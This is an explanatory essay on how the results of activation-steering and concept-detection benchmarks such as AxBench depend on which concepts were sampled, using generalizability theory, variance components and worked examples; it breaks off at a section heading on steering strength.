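# How much steering and interpretability results depend on which concepts were tested

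## What these benchmarks sample and what generalizability theory measures

Steering means changing a language model's output by altering its activations while it runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token, or fragment of text. The aim is usually to bring out a particular concept, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "refusal", in the model's text. A related task, concept detection, is to tell from the activations whether a concept is present. Researchers have proposed many methods for both tasks and compare them on benchmarks. A benchmark's builders run every method on a list of concepts, use a scorer to rate the results, and publish averages and a ranking. The usual baselines are prompting and finetuning the model.

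A benchmark's average score describes the concepts that were tested. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of steering, nearly all of them on 500 concepts at a time, and found that prompting did best on average, followed by finetuning. Someone who wants to steer a model on a concept outside the 500 needs to know whether prompting would probably do best there too, and whether the methods would have ranked the same with another sample of 500. The ranking might also change with different instructions for the model to answer, a different model or a different scorer.

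Generalizability theory is a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s for tests and ratings of people. It splits the variation in a set of scores by source, then uses the split to predict how well a result would hold up under other conditions of the same kind.

### Steering methods and the judge

Most methods that work on activations use a steering vector, a direction in activation space that represents the concept. While the model writes, software multiplies the vector by some strength and adds it to the activations at one layer. The text barely changes if the strength is too low and stops making sense if it is too high. The methods differ mainly in how they find the direction.

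Difference-in-means averages the activations over a set of texts that express the concept, does the same for a set that do not, and subtracts one average from the other. It involves no training. Wu and colleagues trace the technique to 2016 work on image generators.

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns a direction whose dot product with an activation predicts whether a concept is present. Probes are made for detection, but researchers can also steer with them by adding the learned direction to the activations. This may not work well. In AxBench, the probe ranked second of twelve methods at detection and second to last at steering.

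Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labelled examples. An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of directions from a dictionary of many thousands, with a penalty for using more than a few. Researchers call these directions features. Another language model then writes a short label for each feature. To steer toward a concept, researchers look for a feature whose label fits and add it to the model's activations.

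Benchmarks score steered text with a judge, a language model that rates the text according to a set of scoring rules. A judge can rate hundreds of thousands of responses more cheaply than any team of human raters could. The choice of judge is also one that the researchers could have made differently.

### AxBench's steering protocol

AxBench is large, and Wu and colleagues describe its steps in enough detail to show where each choice enters.

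1. The team took feature labels from GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and sampled 500 of them as concepts for each of four sites. The sites are layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.
2. For each concept they assembled 144 training examples, half expressing the concept and half not. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the positive examples. The negative ones are ordinary responses from the model under test, and all concepts share them.
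3. For each concept they sampled ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of instructions for testing chat models.
4. The model answered each instruction at 14 steering strengths, in up to 128 tokens. That makes 140 responses per concept for every method that has a strength to set.
5. The judge, gpt-4o-mini again, gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept, 0, 1 or 2 for how well it relates to the instruction, and 0, 1 or 2 for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.
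6. Separately for each method and concept, five of the ten instructions served to pick the strength with the best overall score. The other five, at that strength, supplied the score that counts.

The harmonic mean of three numbers is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A response that mentions the bridge only in passing (1), answers the instruction fully (2) and reads well (2) has reciprocals of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2. Its overall score is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. A fluent response that is full of bridges but ignores the instruction gets ratings of 2, 0 and 2. These average 1.33, but the overall score is zero because any zero rating makes the harmonic mean zero. A single response can therefore score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. SAEs averaged 0.165 across the four sites, so at most about one in six of their responses can have scored above zero.

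At each site, a method with a strength to set produces 70,000 responses, of which 2,500 count toward its score. Prompting and finetuning have no strength to choose, so the team scored one response per test instruction, which also gives 2,500. Full finetuning was too expensive to run on everything, so the team trained and tested it on only the first 20 concepts, at the two Gemma-2-2B sites. The results table lists its average over those 20 concepts alongside the other methods' averages over 500.

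The split in the last step guards against overfitting because a strength that happens to suit five instructions is then tested on five others. The protocol has no matching step for concepts. The closest it comes is using a different concept list at each of the four sites, but the layer also changes between sites, and sometimes the model does too, so a difference in results could come from any of the three.

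### Clark's argument about sampled words

Psychologists who study language ran into this problem long before anyone steered a model. Their experiments test how people respond to a selection of words. In 1964, Edmund Coleman complained that many such studies would hardly be worth doing if their conclusions applied only to the words tested. Herbert H. Clark developed this complaint into a statistical critique in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), whose title became the common name for the problem.

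*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the fallacy with two possible titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and in the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Nearly every researcher would pick the second title. The usual analysis supports only the first, because it treats the participants as a sample of people but the words as fixed, as if those three nouns were the only nouns.

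Suppose that people respond to nouns and verbs equally fast on average, but that response times vary from word to word. Ten nouns and ten verbs drawn from a dictionary will then differ a little by chance. Adding participants makes the averages for these twenty words more precise, so the difference looks more and more certain. The difference is real for these words, but treating it as a difference between nouns and verbs in general would be a false positive, and testing more participants on the same words would not reveal the error.

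In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments and found that the standard tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed real brain-imaging data with a model that treats the stimuli as a sample, and found that the usual approach had inflated test statistics by 50 to 200% in most of the datasets. In their simulations, the inflation depended on how much the stimuli varied and on the numbers of participants and stimuli. With moderate variation between stimuli, the corrected model shrank the standardized effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. When the stimuli did not vary at all, the two models agreed closely, apart from a modest shrinkage with only 16 stimuli.

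Concepts in a steering benchmark correspond to the words in Clark's argument, and further instructions or repeated responses correspond to the extra participants. Adding instructions per concept gives a more precise estimate of how well a method steers toward the tested concepts, but it doesn't add to the sample of concepts. *Independence and generalizability in linguistics* (Winter and Grice, 2021) makes a related point with an example of 28 data points from four people, where the sample size for a claim about people is four. Counted the same way, a claim about concepts at one AxBench site rests on 500 observations per method, not 2,500, and on only 20 for full finetuning. An analyst who runs a statistical test that treats all 2,500 scores as independent commits Clark's fallacy. Averaging the scores within each concept and then comparing two methods concept by concept avoids it.

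Part of a standing objection to Clark in psycholinguistics also applies to steering benchmarks. Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues replied in 1999 that experimenters seldom draw words at random. Instead, they match the words across conditions or rotate them so that every word appears in every condition. According to the summary by Schuurman (2011), they argued that careful matching or rotation removes most of the bias, so the ordinary test is sufficient. Steering benchmarks have this protection because they test nearly all the methods on the same concepts. A list full of easy concepts raises every method's score, and the increase cancels out when the methods are compared.

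Some methods tend to do well on some concepts and other methods on others. This method-by-concept interaction does not drop out, so a new sample of concepts can change the order of the methods. Clark's argument therefore applies to steering benchmarks in a narrower form than to his noun-and-verb experiments. How much it matters depends on the size of the interaction, which has to be measured.

The materials in a language experiment have to be a sample, because the space of possible words and sentences is too large to list (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008). The same is true of the concepts in AxBench, which are phrases in natural language, so a benchmark like it can't test every concept.

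### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in a 1963 article subtitled "a liberalization of reliability theory". Cronbach, Gleser and Harinder Nanda expanded it into a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. The definitions here follow Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001), a standard reference.

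Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term that combines every source of error. This makes it hard to know how to improve a measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies these ideas to AI benchmarks, points out that adding test items will not help if the problem is disagreement between raters. Generalizability theory relaxes the classical theory by keeping a separate error term for each source.

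*An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), uses the usual example of an essay exam. In it, 100 people each write on four topics, and two raters mark every essay. The people are the **object of measurement**, which is what the exam is meant to compare. Topics and raters are **facets**, conditions of measurement that could have been chosen differently. The examiner wants to generalize from these four topics and two raters to a wider range of topics and raters, called the **universe of generalization**.

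A **G-study** (G for generalizability) estimates how much each source adds to the variance of the scores. Each estimate is a **variance component**. NCME's example has these:

| Source | Variance component |
| --- | --- |
| People | 0.25 |
| Topics | 0.06 |
| Raters | 0.02 |
| People by topics | 0.15 |
| People by raters | 0.04 |
| Topics by raters | 0.00 |
| People by topics by raters, with leftover noise | 0.12 |

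Real differences between people account for 0.25 of the total variance of 0.64 in single marks, or 39%. The largest identifiable source of error is the interaction between people and topics, at 0.15, because different candidates do well on different topics. Raters contribute little error. An examiner with money to improve the exam should spend it on more topics, but could not have known this from a single error term.

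A **D-study** (D for decision) uses the components to predict how reliable a proposed exam would be. For three topics and two raters, the module gives a **generalizability coefficient** of 0.74. This is the expected share of the variance in observed differences between people that reflects real differences, and it applies when only the ranking matters. When the level of a score also matters, as with a pass mark, the **dependability coefficient** applies instead. It is lower, at 0.68, because it also accounts for effects such as a hard set of topics, which lowers everyone's scores without changing the ranking but can fail a candidate who deserved to pass.

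Both coefficients depend on what the examiner wants to claim. The calculation above treats topics as a **random facet**, meaning that the tested topics stand for a larger set. If the examiner cares only about these three topics and would use them every time, topics are a **fixed facet**. NCME's coefficients then rise to 0.88 and 0.86 for the same essays and marks, because the claim is narrower. Winter and Grice make the same distinction for dialects in linguistics. A study that compares particular dialects can treat them as fixed, but a study that draws conclusions about dialects in general has to treat them as a sample.

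In a steering benchmark, methods correspond to people, concepts to topics, and judges to raters. Instructions and models are further facets. The people-by-topics component becomes the method-by-concept interaction.

Two facets are **crossed** if every level of one is paired with every level of the other, as topics and raters are in the essay exam. One facet is **nested** in another if each level of the second has its own set of levels of the first. AxBench nests concepts in sites, because each site has its own list of concepts. Within a site, it crosses methods with concepts, except for full finetuning. AxBench has only one judge, so its scores don't indicate how a different judge would have scored the same outputs. The same would be true of an essay exam with one rater.

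### When variance between concepts is error

Stanford AIMS Lab treats AI models as the object of measurement, as leaderboards do. Steering studies more often compare methods, but they can also compare concepts. The choice of object changes which variance counts as error, as a small table of invented scores can show.

| Concept | Method A | Method B | Mean of A and B | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
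| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.4 |
| Legal citations | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Error messages in code | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Odd numbers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.725 | +0.05 |

Suppose first that the aim is to find the better method. A wins by 0.05 on average, but scores vary far more than that across concepts, from 1.2 for the bridge to 0.3 for odd numbers. For this aim, all of that variation is a nuisance. A and B share part of it, and that part moves both averages together. If the bridge were replaced with another concept as hard as odd numbers, both methods would look worse, which would mislead a reader who wanted to know how well A steers, but not one who only wanted to know which method is ahead. The last column shows the part they don't share, as the difference between A and B on each concept. B would win on a list with more concepts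 like the bottom two. If the difference were +0.05 for every concept, A would win on any list of such concepts, however much they varied in difficulty.

Now suppose we want to know which concepts a model can be steered toward. Concepts become the object of measurement, and the spread from 1.2 to 0.3 is the variation we want to measure. Methods become a facet, because A and B stand for all the methods we might have used. The interaction between concepts and methods is still error, because legal citations rank well ahead of error messages under A but behind them under B, so the order of the two concepts depends on the method.

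The two questions also require larger samples of different things. Adding concepts makes the comparison of A and B more reliable, but it does not make any single concept's score more reliable, because errors in a D-study shrink with the number of conditions sampled from each facet, not with the number of objects being compared. A study of which concepts are steerable therefore needs more methods, instructions or judges for each concept it already has.

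## Deciding which concepts a conclusion is meant to cover

The same set of scores can be ample evidence for one claim about steering methods and almost none for another. A G-study therefore begins with a written statement of the universe of generalization, before anyone collects a score. One line per facet is enough. For a comparison of prompting with difference-in-means, a narrow and a broad statement might look like this:

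| Facet | Narrow | Broad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | The 500 labels AxBench used at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B | Any property of text that a user might want to bring out |
| Instructions | Requests like those in Alpaca-Eval | Anything people ask a chatbot |
| Model | Gemma-2-9B | Any instruction-tuned model |
| Judge | gpt-4o-mini with AxBench's scoring rules | Any competent judge, including a person |
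| Claim | Prompting outscores difference-in-means on these 500 concepts | Prompting steers better than difference-in-means |

AxBench very strongly supports the narrow claim, with averages of 1.07 for prompting and 0.16 for difference-in-means. That claim covers only the concepts, model and judge that were tested, so only the instructions are treated as a sample from a larger set. The broad claim treats the concepts, model and judge as samples too. Extending the result to other concepts requires some reason to think that 500 labels from one SAE resemble whatever users will ask for.

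*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately language learners express themselves, describes the universe as the conditions that a researcher considers equally acceptable. This suggests a test for a concept list. If one of the tested concepts were swapped for another from the stated universe, the researcher should be willing to accept the new score as an answer to the same question. If they wouldn't, the stated universe is too wide. The tutorial also warns that scores can generalize without being valid. For example, a judge that rewarded any mention of a concept, however clumsy, could produce scores that generalize very well but measure the wrong thing.

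A narrow universe can still be useful. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, treats writing tasks as a random facet but restricts the universe to timed tasks of the type in one English exam, and draws no conclusions about other tasks. A steering study could similarly restrict its universe to, for example, topics that people tag on Stack Exchange.

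### Where concept lists come from

AxBench's feature labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. About 70% of the concepts concern ordinary text, 15% mathematics and 15% code. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists lean towards token-level concepts, which are about particular words or symbols rather than topics or attitudes.

Taking the concept list from an SAE helps the SAE's score by guaranteeing that every concept has a feature, which a list from elsewhere would not. But it can also lower the score, because a label may misdescribe what its feature does when researchers amplify it. The SAE then steers towards something else and the judge gives it a zero, while prompting and finetuning are unaffected because they work from the words of the label.

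*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticises AxBench's list of concepts because it isn't organised by domain or level of detail. The paper's own benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts, which a language model generated and human annotators checked. Each of its three domains (personality, sentiment and language features) has eight concepts at each of three levels. Level 1 is what to express, such as autonomy. Level 2 is how to express it, for example through self-directed choice. Level 3 is a specific piece of text that the output must contain, such as the word "self-authored".

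The team tested prompting with and without worked examples, difference-in-means, and RePS, which trains a steering vector on pairs of matching and non-matching answers. A judge scored responses as in AxBench, except that the scale runs from 0 to 4. Averaging the published scores for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct over the three domains gives:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
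| Prompting, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompting, three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |

On a benchmark with only level 1 concepts, the four methods would tie. On one with only level 3 concepts, difference-in-means would appear to hardly work at all. Of the two vector methods, difference-in-means is slightly ahead of RePS at level 2 but far behind at level 3. On the other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, only RePS and prompting without examples tie at level 1, and prompting with three examples beats both. Difference-in-means drops sharply at level 3 on all three models.

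Xu and colleagues suggest that this pattern helps explain why prompting did so well on AxBench. If AxBench's concepts mostly resemble level 3, the vector methods were tested where they are weakest. AxBench's lean towards token-level concepts fits this explanation. The explanation is still a guess, because nobody has sorted AxBench's concepts into SteerEval's levels, and asking for "terms related to banking" is looser than requiring a single word.

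Unlike refusal, which is either present in an answer or not, some concepts take many values. "Animals", for example, includes lions, sparrows and geckos. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on six such concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. They chose these concepts partly because earlier researchers had studied how language models represent them. Their score adds diversity to AxBench's three components, so a method that steers towards animals but only produces text about dogs scores badly.

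MAxBench also tests generalization within a concept. For the four concepts that have categories, it includes ten versions of the training data. Five leave out a whole category, such as mammals, and five leave out individual members at random. The results show how much a method depends on which animals it learned from, but not how it would do on emotions or legal terms, because the extra versions don't add to the benchmark's six concepts.

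One of the ten methods, spline fitting, doesn't apply to all six. It draws a curve through the model's representations of successive values, so it needs values that come in an order. Its main test was on days of the week, where it scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.87 for prompting, but 1.71 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.86 for prompting. Any claim about this method can cover only ordered concepts.

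### The Stack Exchange study and AxBench

The clearest example of a new concept list changing a published conclusion concerns SAEs. AxBench's subtitle says that even simple baselines outperform them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply in their own subtitle that SAEs actually can outperform simple baselines. They took their concepts from the tags that users attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose subjects range from cooking to law, and used these tags to choose the features as well:

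1. They ran Gemma-2-9b-it on the posts and recorded, for each SAE feature, the share of a post's tokens on which it was active.
2. They treated each feature as a detector that predicts a tag whenever this share passes a threshold, and scored its predictions against the users' tags. The score was a version of F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the flagged posts have the tag) and recall (how many of the tagged posts the feature flags), adjusted for how common the tag is.
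3. They dropped rare tags, with a cutoff of 50 occurrences.
4. They dropped features with a low output score, a measure of how strongly a feature influences what the model writes.
5. They kept the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag.

They then steered with each pair at layers 17 and 32 and scored the text by AxBench's rules. They show the averages only as plots. They report that SAE steering on several forums matched AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. That score is about 0.6 on this model, where AxBench's SAEs had scored 0.19 and 0.14 at its two layers. Prompting still scored higher. They could not repeat the result on Llama-3.1-8B because they could not steer that model well with the available SAEs.

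The reversal is therefore a partial one, against the baselines other than prompting. Several things changed at once between the two studies:

| Choice | AxBench | Stack Exchange study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | Automatic feature labels | Users' tags |
| SAE feature | The one the label describes | The one that best matches the tag |
| Concepts without a good feature | Kept | Dropped |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
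| Intervention | Adds the feature's direction | Sets the feature's activation to a chosen value |
| Strengths tried | 14 | 20 |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |

The last four rows probably explain little. Jørgensen and Hansen ran their procedure on 100 random Neuronpedia features with the official labels, and describe the reference performance as largely consistent with their results. If the layers or the extra strengths were responsible for the gain, these 100 features should have gained too. Wu and colleagues also tried setting activations to a chosen value, which did worse than adding the direction. AxBench chose a strength for each concept, so choosing one for each pair was not a change, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used a single strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen also used sparser SAEs, with only about ten features active per token, but their ablation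 found that sparsity made little difference.

The remaining possible explanations for the SAEs' improvement are the concepts and the features. Prompting doesn't use features, so it shows the effect of the concepts alone, and its scores rose clearly on the Stack Exchange tags. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands these simpler labels better. Whatever the reason, the tags are easier concepts, and some of the SAEs' improvement must come from that.

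The same point undermines the comparison with LoRA. Its reference score comes from AxBench's labels, and nobody ran it on the tags, so the comparison is between SAEs on an easy list and LoRA on a hard one. LoRA would probably have scored higher on the easier list too, though we don't know by how much. The same problem applies to difference-in-means and the other baselines carried over from AxBench. Prompting is the only baseline that was tested on the same concepts as the SAEs, and it still scored higher than they did.

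Easier concepts can't fully explain the result, though. On the judge's concept rating, which leaves out fluency and relevance, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed. A list that was merely easier would have raised both methods' scores and left the gap unchanged, unless prompting was already too close to the maximum of 2 to improve. In generalizability theory, the shared rise is an effect of concepts and the narrowing of the gap is a method-by-concept interaction, and only the interaction bears on which method is better.

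In an ablation, Jørgensen and Hansen compared random features with the ones their pipeline selected, using the original Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected features steered better, even when the pipeline skipped the output score. So the gain does not depend on replacing automatic labels with tags. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the features. A feature that matches a popular tag will tend to have a label about a popular topic, so selecting features also selects concepts.

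To separate the effect of how features are chosen from the effect of the concept list, we would need to run both selection methods on both lists. AxBench comes close to supplying one of the missing combinations. For each concept, Wu and colleagues also tested the feature that best separated their labelled examples, instead of the one the label came from. At layer 31, this raised the score only from 0.140 to 0.143. However, this method had to choose a feature for every concept, while the Stack Exchange pipeline could discard a tag that no feature matched well.

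Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, filtered AxBench's 1,000 pairs of concept and feature for Gemma-2-9B by output score. The SAE score nearly tripled. At layer 31 it was the highest of all the methods that work on activations, and at layer 20 it reached 90.7% of the best such method's score. But each AxBench concept belongs to one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept, and the higher score covers fewer concepts. The output score made only a modest difference in the Stack Exchange study, perhaps because matching features to tags had already removed most of the features that do nothing.

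Both improvements came when concepts could be skipped, and the one attempt at better features when none could be skipped brought no improvement. This suggests that SAEs steer well towards some concepts and badly towards many others, and that much of the disagreement is about which concepts count. Researchers should expect results like Jørgensen and Hansen's if they can choose a topic to suit the available features, but results closer to AxBench's if they start with a concept in mind, unless it happens to be a popular topic. The cutoff on rare tags also matters because, as Jørgensen and Hansen note, an SAE is more likely to learn a feature for a topic that appears often in its training data. Ordinary F1 did poorly in their early trials but worked well later, and they suspect the reason was that they had raised the cutoff from 20 to 50.

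The team tuned the pipeline by hand on seven forums at layer 32, and also tested the conclusion on forums not used for tuning (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics) and at layer 17. Results varied somewhat between forums, but the overall pattern was similar. This is good evidence about Stack Exchange topics in general, but little evidence about concepts like AxBench's.

### Chance variation and a change of list

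Two kinds of error can make a benchmark's result wrong for the concepts someone cares about. The first is chance, since another 500 labels from Neuronpedia would give slightly different averages, and this difference shrinks as the sample grows. The second arises when the list differs systematically from the concepts the claim is about. Testing more concepts from the same list doesn't reduce this error.

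Let σ be the standard deviation, across the concepts on a list, of the difference between two methods' scores. Let μ(list) be the average difference over the whole pool that the list came from, and μ(target) the average over the concepts in the claim. With n concepts drawn at random from the pool, the expected squared error is

σ²/n + (μ(list) − μ(target))²

Suppose that σ is 0.6 and the two averages differ by 0.3. With 500 concepts, the chance error is 0.6/√500, or 0.027, and the total error is √(0.027² + 0.3²), or 0.301. With 2,000 concepts, the chance error and the error bar on the plot are half as large, but the total error only falls to 0.300.

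SteerEval shows how large the second term can be. On Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means is 0.04 ahead of prompting without examples at level 1 and 3.03 behind at level 3. A study of eight thousand level 1 concepts would measure the 0.04 lead very precisely but would not detect the 3.03 deficit at level 3.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that in benchmarks with language-model judges, as with essay raters, adding test items does not reduce the error that comes from judges favouring different systems. The same argument applies to concepts if we treat whole concept lists as a facet, with concepts nested in them. The error that comes from lists favouring different methods shrinks with the number of lists, not the number of concepts in each, and most benchmarks have only one list.

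*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats whole benchmarks as a sample in a G-study of five models on four safety benchmarks, using four kinds of scaffold (the software around a model that manages its prompts and steps). The interaction between models and benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the variance, and the generalizability coefficient for ranking the models was only 0.25. A D-study predicted 0.51 for twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. These estimates are very rough because there were only five models, and the confidence interval for the coefficient runs from 0 to 0.88. Still, a ranking of models on those four benchmarks is weak evidence of how they would rank on four others.

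No one can do this calculation for steering by pooling the published lists. AxBench scores from 0 to 2 with gpt-4o-mini, SteerEval scores from 0 to 4 with gpt-4.1-mini, and MAxBench uses a Qwen model as its judge and adds diversity to the score. They also test different models and methods, so a difference between two benchmarks' results could come from any of these. To measure the effect of the list, a study has to run the same methods on concepts from at least two lists with everything else the same, as Jørgensen and Hansen did for prompting and SAEs, though not for LoRA. Comparing two halves of one list would measure only the chance error.

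### The objection that concept lists are not random samples

Nobody drew any of these lists at random from all possible concepts, which are too numerous to list. They are convenience samples, taken from Neuronpedia or suggested by a language model. A critic can argue that statistics which treat concepts as a random facet don't apply to them, because those statistics assume random sampling.

The concepts tested are not a representative sample of possible concepts, and the same is true of models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when a finding about the inner workings of one language model should hold for others. Trott concedes that the models available for study are not a representative sample of possible models, because the models that exist depend on research and commercial interests, but replies that a question doesn't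 become unimportant because it is hard to investigate. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how to handle the statistics, for which there are three workable approaches.

A researcher who lists concepts and samples from that list can validly generalize to the whole list, however odd it is. AxBench's 500 concepts can represent the pool of labels they came from, and the 100 random features in the Stack Exchange study can represent theirs. The 50 best matches in the same study can't represent all of a forum's tags, because the pipeline chose them for being unusual. Trott takes a similar approach to models and starts from a very narrow population. For each of four small Pythia models, it consists of the nine released training runs, which differ only in their random seed. Attention heads that attend to the previous token appeared at nearly the same point in training in every run but in different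 places in the network, so within this small population their timing generalizes but their location does not.

Even when concepts are sampled from a stated pool, that pool may not resemble the concepts a broader claim covers. Reporting results separately for each type of concept, as SteerEval does with its levels, helps because readers can weight the results to suit their own needs. On Gemma-2-9B, RePS scores 0.06 higher than prompting without examples at level 1 and 1.20 lower at level 3. For a mixture of those two levels, prompting is better if more than about one concept in twenty is at level 3. The 0.06 difference is based on 24 concepts and could easily be chance, in which case prompting is at least as good for any mixture. Separating results by type protects only against differences that the benchmark's builders thought of. SteerEval's levels, for example, would not have revealed that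 SAEs do better on popular topics.

The remaining answer is to treat the list of concepts as fixed and narrow the claim to match, which changes the calculation as well as the wording. When an analyst fixes a facet, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains for models, its interaction with the object of measurement (divided by the number of levels tested) counts as real variance instead of error. For a steering benchmark, this would apply to the method-by-concept interaction, and the coefficient would rise as it did for the essay exam. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* has only two writing tasks per candidate and reports the fixed version in a supplement alongside the random one. Benchmark authors could also report both versions without further testing.

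Treating the concepts as fixed is a good choice for a company that needs to steer towards the same thirty concepts every day. The error bars are smaller, but the conclusion covers only the concepts tested. A researcher who rejects a random-effects analysis because the concepts weren't chosen at random therefore also gives up the claim about other concepts.

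## Laying out the study and estimating the variance components

After stating the universe of generalization, a researcher has to collect scores in a pattern that separates the facets. The pattern matters more than the number of scores. AxBench produced 70,000 responses at each site for every method with an adjustable strength, and an analyst still could not estimate some of the variance components from them.

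### The score as a sum of effects

Take a study in which methods (m) steer language models (l) towards concepts (c) while the models answer prompts (p), and judges (j) rate the text. Generalizability theory writes each score as a sum:

X = μ + ν(m) + ν(c) + ν(p) + ν(l) + ν(j) + interactions + e

Here μ is the average over the universe, and ν(m) is how far one method's average lies above or below it. The other single-letter terms work the same way, so an easy concept has a positive ν(c). An interaction is the part of a score that the simpler effects don't predict. Suppose difference-in-means is 0.2 below average and "refusal" is 0.3 above it. Adding these predicts that difference-in-means will score 0.1 above average on refusal. If it actually scores 0.4 above, the interaction ν(mc) for that pair is 0.3. The residual, e, is the part of the score that would change if the model wrote its answer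 again and the judge rated the new answer under identical conditions.

Methods and four facets give 31 effects: five single ones, ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and one set of all five. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) estimated 31 components from a study with the same design, with patients in place of methods. Analysts assume the effects are independent, so the variance of a single score is the sum of all the components. Sixteen of the 31 involve the method. One is σ²(m), the real differences between methods, and the other fifteen are interactions that can change the methods' order. Few steering studies need all 31. A study with methods, concepts and judges has seven effects, and most of what follows uses that design or a smaller one.

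### Crossing and repeating

A study can estimate an interaction only if it crosses the facets that interact. To find out whether judges favour different methods, for example, at least two judges have to score text from the same methods, preferably the same text. Judges are the easiest facet to cross, because a second judge can rate responses that already exist. Adding prompts requires generating more text. Adding models takes the most work, because researchers have to train every steering vector again for each new model, and SAE steering only works on models for which someone has trained SAEs. Crossing five methods, 100 concepts, four prompts and two models requires 4,000 texts at a single steering strength, or 8,000 scores with two judges.

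If each combination has only one score, the highest-order interaction can't be separated from the residual. Suppose the simpler effects predict 0.9 for method A on "legal citations", and its one response scores 1.5. Method A may suit legal citations, or the model may have happened to write a good answer that time. Only repeated trials of the same combination can separate these explanations. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem with test questions, where a single correct answer may reflect knowledge or a lucky guess.

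Leaving the two variance components merged does not harm a comparison of methods if the remedy is more concepts, because adding concepts reduces the error from both. It does matter when choosing between more concepts and more responses per concept, since extra responses reduce only the noise. Repeating a random subset of the combinations is enough to estimate the amount of noise.

A researcher can repeat the response, by having the model write a second one, or the rating, by having the judge rate the same response again. AxBench's judge ran at temperature 1.0, where a language model's answers vary from run to run, so a second rating could have differed from the first. The protocol has only one response and one rating for each instruction and strength, so it can't separate the two kinds of noise. Each repeat also has to be newly generated. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service that passed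 requests to the judges initially returned a stored copy of the first rating for 99.8% of the repeated ratings, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The stored copies were detected only because the study had logged an identifier for every response.

### What AxBench's nesting hides

Each AxBench site has its own concept list, so no analysis of the scores can fully separate the effect of a site from the difficulty of its concepts.

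Prompting offers a partial check on whether the concept lists differ in difficulty, because it doesn't touch any layer. The two lists for each model were about equally hard for prompting, which scored 0.698 with the layer 10 list and 0.731 with the layer 20 list on Gemma-2-2B, and 1.075 and 1.072 with the two lists on Gemma-2-9B. Difference-in-means fell from 0.297 to 0.178 between the earlier and later layers of Gemma-2-2B, and from 0.322 to 0.158 between those of Gemma-2-9B. The change of layer is the most likely explanation. But the later lists might contain more of the concepts on which difference-in-means does poorly, and this method-by-concept interaction wouldn't show up in prompting's scores. Wu and colleagues could have settled this for most methods by using the same 500 concepts at all four sites. The SAEs would have needed new features chosen, since each labelled feature belongs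 to one SAE.

Instructions are also nearly nested in concepts, because the protocol draws a new set of ten for each concept. *Generalizability Theory in R* (Huebner and Lucht, 2019) sets out which effects each kind of nesting merges. If every person taking a test gets their own items, an item's general difficulty merges with that person's particular difficulty with it. Similarly, in AxBench, an instruction that is hard for every concept looks the same as one that clashes with the concept it was paired with. This matters little when comparing methods, because neither effect involves the method. The nesting is also incomplete, because Alpaca-Eval has only 805 instructions to fill the 2,500 places for scored instructions at each site, so each instruction appears with about three concepts on average.

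The five scored instructions per concept also act as repeats within each combination of method and concept, so an analyst with the individual scores could estimate the method-by-concept interaction separately from the variation between responses.

### Steering strength as part of the design

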